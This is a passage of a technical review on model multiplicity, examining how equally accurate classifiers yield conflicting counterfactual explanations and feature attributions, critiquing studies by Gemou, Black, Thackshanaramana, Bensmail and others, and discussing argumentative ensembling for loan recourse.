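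They conclude that rules set in advance are more promising than detection afterwards. A regulator could require providers to declare their seeds, settings and search budget before they generate anything. Stefanowski describes a selection rule that would fit such a scheme. It runs several generators and discards any counterfactual if another is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the rest. It then selects the remaining counterfactual closest to a hypothetical ideal that has the best value on every criterion. The provider would still choose the generators and the criteria. Even if an auditor can reproduce the reported result, the provider may have tried other procedures first and not disclosed them.

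### How data scientists handle conflicting explanations

People who do not want to mislead anyone also have to choose between explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* reports interviews with 25 data scientists who use feature attributions at work. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Nearly all thought the numbers from different methods were not comparable, so they looked at the top features, their order and their signs.

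The researchers turned these answers into six measures, four of which compare the top features. Suppose one method's top features, in order of importance, are income (+), debt (−), age (+) and savings (+), and another's are income (+), debt (+), savings (+) and job (+).

| Measure | What has to match | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | The feature | 3/4 |
| Rank agreement | The feature and its position | 2/4 |
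| Sign agreement | The feature and its sign | 2/4 |
| Signed rank agreement | The feature, its position and its sign | 1/4 |

The other two measures, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare how the explanations order a set of features chosen by the user. Both lists rank income above debt and debt above savings, so both measures give the maximum of 1 for these three features. Whether the two explanations conflict therefore depends heavily on the measure.

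The researchers then surveyed 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. (The paper's introduction gives the number as 24.) Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for a neural network's predictions on the COMPAS data. In 68% of their answers, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. Their reasons for preferring one explanation had little to do with the particular prediction. In 33% of cases they cited the method's theory or how recently it was published, and in 23% they thought LIME or SHAP was more suitable for tables of data. In another 32%, they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky when the purpose is to find out whether a model works in an unexpected way, because it favours explanations that make the model look sensible.

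Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or didn't know what to do, therefore comes from 12 of these 14 people. The sample is small and informal, but nobody in it described an established procedure.

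### A control for comparing two models

For counterfactuals, a fairly simple procedure can separate the effect of the models from the effect of the method. It adapts the two-seed design that Hwang and colleagues used for SHAP.

1. Choose people to whom both models give the same label. Fix the generator, distance, constraints and search budget, and choose the seeds and the measure of difference before looking at any results.
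2. Run the generator several times on each model, with a new seed each time.
3. Compare the runs on the same model with each other. This is the variation within a model.
4. Compare each run on one model with each run on the other. This is the variation between models.
5. Test every counterfactual on the other model.

Unless researchers rerun the generator on the same model with different seeds, they can easily mistake the seed's effect for a difference between models. When Hinns and colleagues used DiCE's random search, a new generator seed shifted the average number of changed features more than retraining the model did.

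The last step matters because many generators use the model's score to guide the search. If two models always give the same label but have different scores, the search can end in consistently different places, so the variation between models exceeds the variation within them. The two comparisons can combine in four ways:

| Variation between models | Test on the other model | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
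| Similar to that within a model | All counterfactuals valid | No conflict found |
| Similar to that within a model | Some invalid | The models disagree about those points, perhaps only because one is slightly stricter |
| Clearly larger | All valid | The search behaves differently on the two models, but no conflict found in their labels |
| Clearly larger | Some invalid | The models' rules differ, and the features that change may show how |

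The following numbers are invented. Models A and B both reject an applicant with an income of £30,000 and savings of £5,000. The generator may change only one of the two features, and it returns the first change that works. On the first run, it raises her income for model A and her savings for model B, so the models seem to decide on different grounds. Five runs on each model give:

| Run | Model A | Model B |
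|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income £38,000 | Savings £14,000 |
| 2 | Savings £13,000 | Income £37,000 |
| 3 | Income £37,000 | Savings £13,000 |
| 4 | Income £39,000 | Income £38,000 |
| 5 | Savings £14,000 | Savings £15,000 |

Five runs on one model make ten pairs. For model A, three runs change income and two change savings, so 3 × 2 = 6 of the ten pairs change different features, or 60%. For model B, two runs change income and three change savings, which also gives 60%. Between the models there are 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, of which 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 13 change different features, or 52%. The two models' counterfactuals therefore differ no more than those for a single model. If each model also approves all five counterfactuals found for the other, the apparent conflict disappears. Both models would accept either a higher income or more savings, and the seed determined which of these the generator found first.

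With this table, a dishonest analyst could report a conflict by showing only the first run, or agreement by showing only the fourth.

In a real conflict, all five runs on model A might change income and all five on model B might change savings. The variation would then be 0% within each model and 100% between them. To check whether chance could explain this, we can shuffle the ten counterfactuals into two groups of five. Only two of the 252 possible splits separate income from savings completely, so if the models made no difference, we would see such a result less than 1% of the time. We would then expect the last step to confirm that each model rejects the other's counterfactuals.

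For a larger group of applicants, one can average the rates and do the shuffling separately for each person. The tests on the other model still need checking one by one, because an average can hide a few serious conflicts. If the generator is deterministic, reruns on the same model don't vary, so any difference between the models will look like a conflict. In that case, it makes sense to repeat the comparison with a second generator or, where the model allows it, an exact solver.

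## How often models that agree give different explanations

Studies define agreement differently and compare different kinds of explanation, so there is no single figure for how often models that agree give different explanations. Two studies examine counterfactuals directly, and several others compare feature attributions. Attributions are weaker evidence because they can differ even between models that agree on the label of every input.

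### Equal accuracy, unequal distances

Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, tested classifiers with two parts. A pretrained encoder turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. A linear classifier head then uses the embedding to compute a score for each label, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest score. The researchers trained only the heads.

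They searched for counterfactuals among the embeddings. For each input, the target was the label with the second-highest score, and the search went as follows:

1. Start at the input's embedding.
2. Take a step in the direction that raises the target label's score fastest.
3. If this leads further than a fixed radius from the start, move back to that radius.
4. Stop when the label changes or the steps run out.

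The success rate is the share of inputs whose label changes. For each dataset, the researchers compared the two encoders with the closest accuracy. The gaps between them were:

| Dataset | Encoders | Accuracy | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | ResNet-50, ViT | 1 point | 65 points | 47 |
| Synthetic shapes | ResNet-50, ViT | 1 point | 53 points | 57 |
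| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50, ViT | 1 point | 27 points | 29 |
| Film reviews | BERT, RoBERTa | 0 points | 19 points | 44 |
| Film posters with plot summaries | CLIP, SigLIP2 | 2 points | 15 points | 6 |

A gap of 65 points means, for example, that the search could change the label of 80% of the digits with one encoder and only 15% with the other. Gemou and colleagues repeated the comparison for the encoders with the closest loss, but these were the same five pairs, so the repeat isn't an independent check.

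They matched the models on accuracy and did not check whether both gave each input the same label. This probably matters little for the digits. Even if the two models labelled 10% of the digits differently, and all of those digits contributed to the gap, the success rates on the other 90% would still differ by at least 61 points (0.55/0.90). But for the film reviews, different labels on 19% of the inputs could in principle account for the whole gap.

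The search radius is a bigger problem because it was the same for every encoder tested on a dataset, and encoders can use different scales. If an encoder doubles every number in its embeddings and its head halves every weight, the labels stay the same, but every embedding is twice as far from the boundary. A search with a radius of 1.5 would reach a boundary at a distance of 1 but miss it once that distance doubled to 2. Part of the 65-point gap may therefore come from differences in scale.

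Gemou and colleagues tested two corrections for scale in their measure of data support, but not in the search. They also varied the radius and found that the ranking of the models stayed broadly stable. This doesn't settle whether scale affects the ranking, because a model with stretched embeddings would tend to rank low at every radius. One of their case studies suggests that the search settings matter. The standard search failed to change the labels of two digits. The researchers then set the radius and step size according to typical distances in that model, and added a pull towards real examples of the target label. The new search changed both labels in the same model.

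Even with a perfect radius, these results would show only how easily each model's label changes, not what has to change. A point in one encoder's embedding space is not a valid input for the other model's head, so nobody can test it there. The two models might differ only in strictness, like the models with income thresholds of 4 and 7. Such a point also may not correspond to any real image or text.

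### Retraining only the last layer

The problem of scale disappears if all the heads use the same embeddings. Gemou and colleagues froze each encoder and trained several heads on it, changing only their random starting weights. Across 23 combinations of dataset and encoder, the median gap between the highest and lowest success rates was 22 points.

| Dataset | Encoder | Range in accuracy | Range in success rate |
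|---|---|---|---|
| Film posters with summaries | ViT and RoBERTa | 2 points | 59 points |
| Film reviews | BERT | 0 points | 33 points |
| Handwritten digits | ViT | 1 point | 22 points |
| Synthetic shapes | ResNet-50 | 0 points | 13 points |
| Chest X-rays | ViT | 0 points | 6 points |

These are ranges, so they would tend to grow if the researchers trained more heads. In one further case, the DINOv2 encoder on chest X-rays, accuracy varied by 14 points, so those heads were not equally good.

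The search has a flaw that could affect this experiment too. With a linear head, the direction that raises the target's score is the same everywhere, so the search follows a straight line along the target label's weights. The labels, however, depend only on the differences between the labels' weights. Take two heads that score an input $(a, b)$:

| | Score for approve | Score for reject | Approves if | Search direction |
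|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | $a$ | $-a$ | $a > 0$ | (1, 0) |
| Head 2 | $a + 2b$ | $-a + 2b$ | $a > 0$ | (1, 2) |

The two heads give every input the same label. From (−1, 0), the search on head 1 reaches the boundary after a distance of 1. The search on head 2 moves at an angle and needs a distance of 2.24, so it fails with a radius of 2. Retraining from a new random start can produce this kind of difference. With two labels, training changes the two labels' weights by equal amounts in opposite directions, so it doesn't change any part the weights share at the start. Only a penalty on large weights shrinks that part.

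Some of the variation is probably real, but we can't tell how much comes from this flaw. Gemou and colleagues also varied the penalty on large weights, which changed the average distance from the inputs to the boundary. Success rates were lower when this distance was greater, while accuracy hardly changed. They calculated the distance by dividing the gap between the top two scores by the length of the difference between the two labels' weight vectors. A part that both vectors share doesn't affect the result. The formula is exact for a linear head with two labels, so they could have counted the inputs within the radius of the boundary instead of searching.

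They also found that distance to the boundary predicted the search's success much better than accuracy or loss did. Predictions improved further when they added data support, measured as the distance from the input to its 20th-nearest example of the target label. The search succeeds more often when real examples of the target label are nearby.

### Counterfactuals that fail after retraining

In an older experiment, reported in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, Black and colleagues trained a base network on each of six tabular datasets and generated counterfactuals for it with five methods. They then trained 100 more networks with different random seeds and tested the same counterfactuals on them. The table gives the percentage that failed.

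| Generator | German credit | Seizures | Fetal heart monitoring | Warfarin dose | Home-equity credit | Taiwanese credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Manhattan distance | 56 | – | 29 | 35 | 43 | 78 |
| Smallest Euclidean distance | 56 | 77 | 49 | 30 | 61 | 72 |
| Projected gradient descent | 61 | 94 | 9 | 12 | 11 | 24 |
| Van Looveren and Klaise (data support) | 40 | 54 | 18 | 25 | 34 | 53 |
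| Pawelczyk and colleagues (data support) | 35 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 15 | 20 |

Projected gradient descent searches within a small ball around the input and enlarges the ball until the label changes. The dash marks a case where the generator rarely found a counterfactual. In a second experiment, Black and colleagues kept the same starting weights and removed one training example. On the German credit data, this made 20–41% of the counterfactuals fail, depending on the generator.

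These high rates don't show that the networks relied on different features. The closest counterfactual lies right at the base network's boundary. If retraining moves the boundary slightly, and in either direction equally often, the counterfactual will fail about half the time even if every network uses the features in nearly the same way. Rates like 94% need a further explanation. The search finds the point where the base network's boundary comes closest to the input. That network is likely to be unusual there, so most other networks will have their boundary further away.

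The counterfactuals were also not exact. On the German credit data, the generator meant to minimise Euclidean distance returned counterfactuals at an average distance of 4.49, compared with 1.02 for projected gradient descent. Black and colleagues did not require the retrained networks to give the original input the same label, so the failure rate could be higher among networks that agree on that label.

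Their remedy, Stable Neighbor Search, starts from an ordinary counterfactual and looks nearby for a point where the network is confident and its score changes slowly. In practice, it maximises the average score at ten points on the line from zero to the candidate. With different seeds, at most 16% of its counterfactuals failed, but its counterfactuals required larger changes. On the German credit data, the average distance rose from 1.33 to 3.40 when the search started from the Manhattan counterfactuals.

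The paper is from 2022 and tested small networks, so its percentages are mainly of historical interest. Leofante and colleagues' 2023 results for equally good networks support the same conclusion. Gemou and colleagues' 2026 experiment suggests that a new last layer alone can change which counterfactuals a search finds.

### Attributions for inputs with the same label

Most of the evidence on models of different types comes from feature attributions. Thackshanaramana ran the largest comparison, on 24 tabular datasets from medicine, credit, criminal justice and other fields. It included logistic regression, a linear classifier, and four ensembles of decision trees. Three of the ensembles (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) use boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and the fourth is a random forest.

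On average, all five models gave the same label to 68% of the test inputs. Thackshanaramana calculated SHAP values for these inputs and compared each pair of models' explanations using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two explanations put the features in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons and below 0.3 in 18.0%.

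The models agreed on each input in the comparison but not on the whole test set, so they don't meet the paper's definition of prediction-equivalent models. The 35.4% is a rate for individual decisions.

A correlation of 0.5 is also hard to interpret without an example. The paper gives one from the COMPAS data, to illustrate a proposed reliability score:

| Feature | Rank in XGBoost | Rank in logistic regression | Squared difference |
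|---|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Age | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Charge degree | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Juvenile felonies | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Sex | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Race | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 12, so the correlation is $1 - 6 \times 12/(6 \times 35) = 0.66$. The paper reports 0.30, which doesn't match the listed weights. Since 0.66 is above the 0.5 threshold, the two explanations count as agreeing, even though the main reason given to a defendant would be prior convictions under one model and age under the other. Comparing the top features also gives a different result from the correlation across the whole study. In 76.8% of comparisons, the two models differed in at least one of their top three features, and in 8.0% they had none in common.

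### Trees, linear models and neural networks

The average correlation varied with the type of model, from 0.68 between two tree ensembles to 0.42 between a tree ensemble and logistic regression. The overall rate of 35.4% therefore depends on the mix of models in the study, where six of the ten pairs consisted of two tree ensembles.

A smaller experiment added neural networks:

| Pair | Average correlation | Share below 0.5 |
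|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Two tree ensembles | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear model and tree ensemble | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Linear model and neural network | 0.51 | 46.9% |
| Neural network and tree ensemble | 0.51 | 48.8% |

The explanations from two neural networks had almost as little in common as those from a neural network and a tree ensemble. This fits badly with the paper's main claim that the type of model determines the explanation. Thackshanaramana acknowledges this as a limitation and suggests it happens because networks trained from different starting points can make similar predictions but have different attributions.

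The most striking case comes from the Adult census data, where models predict whether a person has a high income. XGBoost and logistic regression differed in at least one of their top three features for 99.5% of 200 people to whom they gave the same label. XGBoost's top features were usually marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were years of education, sex and age. Thackshanaramana points out that a fairness audit based on logistic regression would flag sex, but one based on XGBoost would not.

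XGBoost may still take a person's sex into account without using the feature for sex, because the relationship feature has values such as "husband" and "wife". We also can't tell from the attributions whether either model would give a different label if the person's recorded sex were different. An auditor could find out by changing that entry and running both models again. Thackshanaramana suggests that people would face different recourse under the two types of model, but leaves this for future research.

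Part of the gap between trees and linear models may come from how the explanations were computed. The study used an exact SHAP algorithm for the trees and a sampling-based one for logistic regression, so both the model and the explainer changed in these comparisons. Sampling was unnecessary, since a simple formula gives a linear model's SHAP values. The sampling noise was small, with a variance of 0.007 across repeated runs on one model, against 0.145 between models, but the two algorithms could still differ systematically. When Thackshanaramana used LIME instead on five datasets, the difference in average correlation between tree–tree and tree–linear pairs fell from 0.26 to 0.08.

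### A control that compares a model with itself

Thackshanaramana regards a different experiment as the central result. It used the same training and test data for every model on each of 20 datasets. Explanations from XGBoost and logistic regression had an average correlation of 0.369, and 61.9% of comparisons fell below 0.5. As a control, explanations from XGBoost models trained with different random seeds were also compared, and their correlation was always exactly 1.000. Thackshanaramana concludes that randomness in training explains none of the disagreement.

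A perfect correlation on 20 datasets is suspicious. Bensmail (2026) points out in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* that boosted trees are deterministic unless training randomly samples the rows or columns. XGBoost uses every row and column by default, and Thackshanaramana used the default settings in the main study. If the control did too, changing the seed had no effect and the experiment compared each model with an identical copy. The same applies to a second control with logistic regression, which has only one best solution for given data and a given penalty on large weights.

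The control also inflates the reported effect size of 2.78, which is the difference in average correlation (0.631) divided by the two groups' combined standard deviation. Because the control's standard deviation was zero, the combined figure is $\sqrt{(0.321^2 + 0^2)/2} = 0.227$. In the main study, where both groups varied, the effect size was 0.92.

A random forest would have been a better control, because it draws a new random sample of the data for each tree. Another option is to turn on sampling in XGBoost. Bensmail did this for boosted trees on cancer data and checked that different seeds gave different models, but the models' explanations still concentrated on a single pattern. A proper control might therefore also have shown high agreement between boosted trees, but probably not a correlation of exactly 1.

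### A theorem with conflicting assumptions

Thackshanaramana also offers a proof that the gap between tree ensembles and linear models persists however much data there is. It assumes that the true relationship contains an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The proof has two main steps:

1. If two tree models give the same labels on a growing dataset, they eventually give the same label almost everywhere. Their SHAP values therefore become the same, and the correlation approaches 1.
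2. If a tree model and a linear model give the same labels, their SHAP values still differ, because only the tree model can represent the interaction. The correlation stays below 1 by at least a fixed amount.

The argument in step 1 relies on the labels, not on any property of trees, so it also applies to the pair in step 2. It would give that pair a correlation of 1 as well, which contradicts step 2.

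We can avoid the contradiction if SHAP explains the models' scores instead of their labels and tree models eventually learn the true scores. But then a tree model and a linear model can keep agreeing as the data grows only if the true boundary happens to be straight despite the interaction. In the example with 100 people, where the correct label is positive if exactly one of two features is present, a good tree labels everyone correctly and the best linear classifier gets 75 right. The two models disagree about the other 25, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

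The paper also states that the gap disappears without interactions, since tree and linear models could then represent the same relationships. This is wrong when a feature has a curved effect. For example, if risk is lowest in middle age, a tree can follow the curve but a straight line can't, even if no other feature is involved.

None of this affects the measured correlations. It does mean that the proof gives no reason to expect them in other data.

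### Which sources of randomness matter

Apicella and colleagues provide better evidence about randomness in training. In each pool of 100 neural networks, they varied the starting weights, the order of the training examples, dropout (which switches off random units during training), or all three at once. For each of four attribution methods, they measured the overlap between the features ranked highest in two networks' attributions, using only inputs that both networks gave the same label.

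On the three tabular datasets, different starting weights generally led to the least overlap. They also led to the most conflicting labels, even though fewer of these networks came close to the best accuracy. Changing the order of examples or the dropout had less effect. Varying all three gave much the same results as varying the starting weights alone. On the two image datasets, the effects of these sources of randomness differed much less.

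The results for example order and dropout may be partly peculiar to one starting point, because all the runs with fixed starting weights used the same seed. The overlap measure is also coarse for small datasets. One dataset has 21 features, so the top 5% is a single feature that two networks either share or don't. Neighbouring pixels tend to carry similar information, which may explain the overlap for images better than Apicella and colleagues' suggestion that having more features makes accidental overlap more likely. If two explanations each picked 10% of the features at random, they would share 10% of their picks on average, whether there were 20 features or 3,000. As the researchers note, they also used a different kind of network for images, so the type of data may not be the cause.

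Deliberate choices can affect explanations as much as random ones. In the latest version of work on the EvoXplain method, Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regression models to tell tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes, one model for each combination of 100 ways of splitting the patients into training and test sets and 100 strengths of regularisation, the penalty on large weights. Accuracy differed by only 0.21 percentage points on average between strong and weak regularisation, but the important genes changed. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 splits with strong regularisation and in none with weak regularisation. CCK was among them in 2 splits with strong regularisation and 87 with weak.

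Refitting can make explanations differ even more. Bensmail reconstructed a published procedure for finding biomarkers and repeated it on 20 resamples of the patients. Averaging the explanations gave a list of 50 top genes. The model that best matched this list had only 23 of those genes in its own top 50, and none of the genes was in the top 50 of all 20 models.

These models had similar accuracy, but Bensmail did not ensure that they gave each patient the same label. In the regularisation experiment, Bensmail averaged the explanations over 200 patients near another model's decision boundary. Equally accurate models probably disagree most often about the labels of such borderline patients. Bensmail cites a 2022 study by Brunet and colleagues that found conflicting explanations of the same decision in models with nearly identical overall performance.

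White (2026), in *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons*, studied classifiers that can give an input several labels, such as all the topics of an email. On five datasets, pairs of classifiers differed on an average of 0.4% to 10.7% of label decisions. For one email topic, logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier shared none of their 20 most important words. For another topic, three types of classifier all ranked the same word first.

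White suggests that classifiers disagree about features when no single feature dominates. In all five datasets, greater measured dominance was associated with less disagreement, but the association was statistically significant in only two. White also took each classifier's importance scores from its own internals, so the scores don't all measure the same thing. Disagreement rates can also be low just because a label is rare. If two classifiers each assign a label to 1% of emails, they agree on at least 98% of the emails even if they never assign it to the same one.

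### What each study held fixed

None of these studies compared the exact counterfactuals of models that give the same labels on a whole test set. Their rates measure different things, so they can't be averaged.

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | Agreement between the models | What the study compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemou and colleagues, encoders | Encoder and head | Dataset, search settings | Similar accuracy | Success rate of a search |
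| Gemou and colleagues, heads | Starting weights of the head | Encoder, dataset, search settings | Similar accuracy in most cases | Success rate of a search |
| Black and colleagues | Random seed or one training example | Network design, counterfactuals | Not required for the original input | Whether counterfactuals keep their label |
| Thackshanaramana, main study | Type of model, SHAP algorithm | Dataset, input | Same label for the input from all five models | Order of features by SHAP |
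| Thackshanaramana, control | Random seed, probably without effect | Training and test data, type of model | Complete, if the models were identical | Order of features by SHAP |
| Apicella and colleagues | One source of randomness or all three | Network design, dataset, attribution method | Similar accuracy and same label for the input | Overlap of top features |
| Bensmail, regularisation | Strength of regularisation | Patients within each split, attribution method | Similar accuracy | Top 50 genes, averaged over patients |
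| White | Type of classifier, importance measure | Dataset | Most label decisions the same | Top features or their order |

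## Finding and resolving conflicts in a group of models

A bank with several equally good models can keep them all and let them vote on each applicant, so that no single model's quirks decide a case. The vote settles the label, but the bank still has to tell a rejected applicant what to change, and the models that voted against her may give different answers.

### What a majority vote leaves out

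Suppose the bank has the three loan models from the earlier examples. Model 1 requires an income of at least 4 (in tens of thousands of pounds), model 2 requires savings of at least 4, and model 3 requires an income of at least 4 and savings of at least 1. All three reject the applicant at (3, 2). The table shows how each model labels the three exact counterfactuals.

| | (4, 2), found for model 1 | (3, 4), found for model 2 | (4, 2), found for model 3 |
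|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Approve | Reject | Approve |
| Model 2 | Reject | Approve | Reject |
| Model 3 | Approve | Reject | Approve |

*Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) considers two simple ways to add counterfactuals to a vote. Augmented ensembling returns the counterfactuals of all the models in the majority. Here it would give the applicant both (4, 2) and (3, 4), each of which fails for at least one model. Robust ensembling returns only the counterfactuals that are valid for every model in the majority, so here it would return none.

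### Models and counterfactuals as arguments

Jiang and colleagues' own method, argumentative ensembling, borrows from computational argumentation, a field that studies how to select a consistent position from arguments that conflict. It treats every model and every counterfactual as an argument. For models 1 and 2 alone, it works as follows:

1. List the arguments: model 1, model 2, (4, 2) and (3, 4).
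2. Record an attack between any two models that give the applicant different labels. There is none here, because both models reject her.
3. Record an attack between a model and any counterfactual that fails for it. Model 1 and (3, 4) attack each other, and so do model 2 and (4, 2).
4. Record a support between each model and its own counterfactual.
5. Combine the two relations. Model 1 attacks (3, 4), and (3, 4) supports model 2, so model 1 indirectly attacks model 2.
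6. Find the sets of arguments that contain no conflict, do not attack anything they support, and can answer every attack from outside with an attack of their own. Discard any set that fits inside a larger one of this kind, and return the largest that remains.

In step 5 the models conflict even though they give the applicant the same label. Two sets remain after step 6: model 1 with (4, 2), and model 2 with (3, 4). The sets are the same size, so the method picks one at random.

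Adding model 3 breaks the tie. The counterfactuals for models 1 and 3 are each valid under the other model, so the two models and their counterfactuals form a set of four arguments that excludes model 2. The applicant learns that she should raise her income. But this result depends on which models the bank trained. If it had trained two more models that use only savings, the advice would have been to save more.

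The bank can also rank its models, for example by accuracy or simplicity. Each counterfactual then has the same rank as its model, and an argument attacks another only if it ranks at least as high. If model 2 ranks highest, models 1 and 3 and their counterfactuals cannot attack model 2 or its counterfactual (3, 4), so the method returns only those two.

When all models rank equally, the result is simpler to describe. *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (Jiang, Rago and colleagues, 2025) proves that each model and its counterfactual can be merged into a single argument. Every attack between arguments goes both ways, so any set without conflict can defend itself. The method therefore returns the largest group of models that give the same label and for which all of the group's counterfactuals are valid.

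### Six requirements

Jiang and colleagues state six properties that a result should have, and prove which methods guarantee them for classifiers with two labels.

| Property | What it requires | Augmented ensembling | Robust ensembling | Argumentative ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emptiness | At least one model and one counterfactual | Yes | No | Yes |
| Non-triviality | More than one model | With three or more models | With three or more models | Under certain conditions |
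| Model agreement | All returned models give the input the same label | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority vote | No other label has more votes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual validity | Every returned counterfactual is valid for every returned model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual coherence | The result includes a model exactly when it includes that model's counterfactual | Yes | No | Yes |

No method can guarantee all six. If the bank has only models 1 and 2, coherence and validity together rule out returning both, so the method must return one model or none.

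Argumentative ensembling can overrule the majority. Suppose three of five models reject a loan applicant and two approve her. Each rejecting model's counterfactual fails for the other two rejecting models, while each approving model's counterfactual also works for the other approving model. The approving pair is then the largest consistent group, so the bank approves her. This is a strange basis for a decision, because the pair's counterfactuals describe changes that would get her rejected, and she gets the loan because those changes would flip both models' decisions.

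Jiang and colleagues say that giving up the majority vote makes the other guarantees possible, but a bank could have both by taking the vote first and applying the method only to the models in the majority. The result would have the majority's label, as their definition requires, and would keep the guarantees of non-emptiness, agreement, validity and coherence. However, the group might shrink to a single model more often, and the bank would lose its favourite model whenever that model was outvoted.

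### How much conflict a vote can hide

The 2024 paper tested these methods on data about home-equity credit, rearrest (COMPAS) and German credit. For each dataset, the researchers trained 150 small neural networks with different random seeds, training samples and layer sizes. They drew groups of 10, 20 or 30 networks and generated one counterfactual per network for each test case. The ranges in the table cover the three group sizes. Argumentative ensembling used no ranking.

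| | Home-equity credit | COMPAS | German credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that vote with the majority | 94% | 98% | 81–82% |
| Majority models for which an average counterfactual is valid | 62–66% | 53–57% | 73–76% |
| Cases where no counterfactual is valid for the whole majority | 34–41% | 51–60% | 44–70% |
| Models in the group that argumentative ensembling selects | 46–50% | 31–37% | 55–58% |
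| Cases where that group has the majority's label | 98% | 99% | 94–96% |

Of the networks for the three datasets, the COMPAS networks agree most about labels and least about counterfactuals. On average, 98% of them predict the same label, but only about a third belong to the selected group, so looking only at the votes would reveal almost no conflict. Three datasets are too few to tell whether high agreement on labels usually goes with low agreement on counterfactuals, but COMPAS shows that the two can occur together.

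As in other tests of cross-model validity, some of these conflicts may only be slight differences in strictness. The failures of robust ensembling would also be less serious for many applicants than they look. If the bank decides by vote, an applicant only needs to satisfy enough of the models that rejected her to win the next vote. With the three loan models, (4, 2) is enough, because models 1 and 3 would outvote model 2. The vote is a classifier, so a generator could search directly for counterfactuals that change its result. Validity for the whole majority matters more if the bank might later replace the vote with one of the models.

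Both papers conclude that argumentative ensembling finds valid counterfactuals without compromising accuracy. This is roughly true on the home-equity credit and COMPAS data, where its accuracy without a ranking was always within one percentage point of the vote's. But in the 2024 paper's test on the German data with 30 networks, its accuracy without a ranking was 68.3%, compared with 71.0% for the vote.

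Accuracy was higher when the researchers ranked the networks by accuracy, but this result is not very informative. A model ranked above all the others always belongs to the selected group, and everything in the group has the same label, so the method repeats the top model's predictions. The researchers ranked the networks by accuracy on the same test cases they used to evaluate the methods, so the reported accuracy is the score of the network that did best on the test.

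The 2025 paper compares four definitions of an acceptable set and proves that they reduce to two. The looser of these can in theory return counterfactuals without any model, though this almost never happened in the experiments. Selecting a group took almost no time with fewer than 30 networks, but noticeably longer as the number approached 100.

### One counterfactual for every model

Robust ensembling can choose only from the counterfactuals that the generator found for the individual models, so it may return nothing even when a jointly valid counterfactual exists. For models 1 and 2, the nearest jointly valid one is (4, 4), at a distance of 2.24, compared with 1 or 2 for the individual models' counterfactuals.

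Pawelczyk and colleagues derive an upper limit on the average size of such joint changes for two models, taken over everyone whom at least one of the models rejects. The limit rises with the errors each model makes among the people it rejects, how far their scores are from the threshold, and the average difference between the two models' scores. Overall accuracy does not appear directly in the limit, since people whom both models approve need no advice.

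The proof assumes that anyone whose scores are close to both thresholds is also close to a point that both models approve. Suppose one model's score is income minus 4 and the other's is savings minus 4, both with a threshold of zero. An applicant whose larger shortfall is $s$ can get both models' approval with a change of at most $\sqrt{2}\,s$, so the assumption holds with a constant of $\sqrt{2}$. If the regions that two models approve barely overlap, the constant can be so large that the limit is of little use, and if they don't overlap, no constant works.

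The difference in scores is also an unreliable sign of counterfactual disagreement. Both models give someone with an income of 3 and savings of 3 the same score, −1, but one requires a change to (4, 3) and the other a change to (3, 4). The joint change that satisfies both models has a size of 1.41, compared with 1 for either model alone.

### Protection against a continuous set of models

A bank may want advice that also works for models it hasn't trained yet. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2025) searches for a counterfactual that is valid for every model in an approximation of the Rashomon set. The method starts from the best linear model and estimates which other weights would raise the loss by at most a tolerance ε. Near the best weights, these form approximately an ellipsoid, which is longer in directions where the loss rises more slowly.

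An ellipsoid contains infinitely many models, but there is a formula for the lowest score that any of them gives an input $x$. All of them approve $x$ if

$$\hat\theta^\top x-\sqrt{2\varepsilon\,x^\top H^{-1}x}\ \ge\ t$$

Here $\hat\theta$ contains the best model's weights, $t$ is the threshold, and the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The best model's score must exceed the threshold by a safety margin, which is larger when the input's score depends heavily on weights that the data leave uncertain.

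The model rejects the applicant with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$ because $2a + b$ is below 10. Suppose the weight on $a$ could move by up to 0.1 and the weight on $b$ by up to 0.2, though not both by the full amount at once. The margin is then $\sqrt{(0.1a)^2+(0.2b)^2}$. At her ordinary counterfactual, (3.2, 3.6), the margin is 0.79 and the best model's score is exactly 10, so the least favourable model scores her at 9.21 and rejects her. The nearest point that all the models approve is about (3.58, 3.66). It is 1.71 from her current position, compared with 1.34 for the ordinary counterfactual, and the change relies a little more on $a$, whose weight is better known.

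Turbal and colleagues prove that a larger tolerance requires a larger change unless the ordinary change is zero. They also offer a data-supported version that calculates each training example's lowest score and returns the nearest example that passes.

For neural networks, ElliCE varies only the last layer, so its formula gives no guarantee for a network that has learned different internal features, or for another type of model. To test ElliCE more broadly, the researchers generated alternative networks by retraining, adding random noise to the weights (dropout), and deliberately perturbing the weights. The table gives the percentage of counterfactuals that were valid for all the alternatives. The other methods in the table were also designed to produce robust counterfactuals.

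| Dataset | Method | Retrained | Dropout | Perturbed | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
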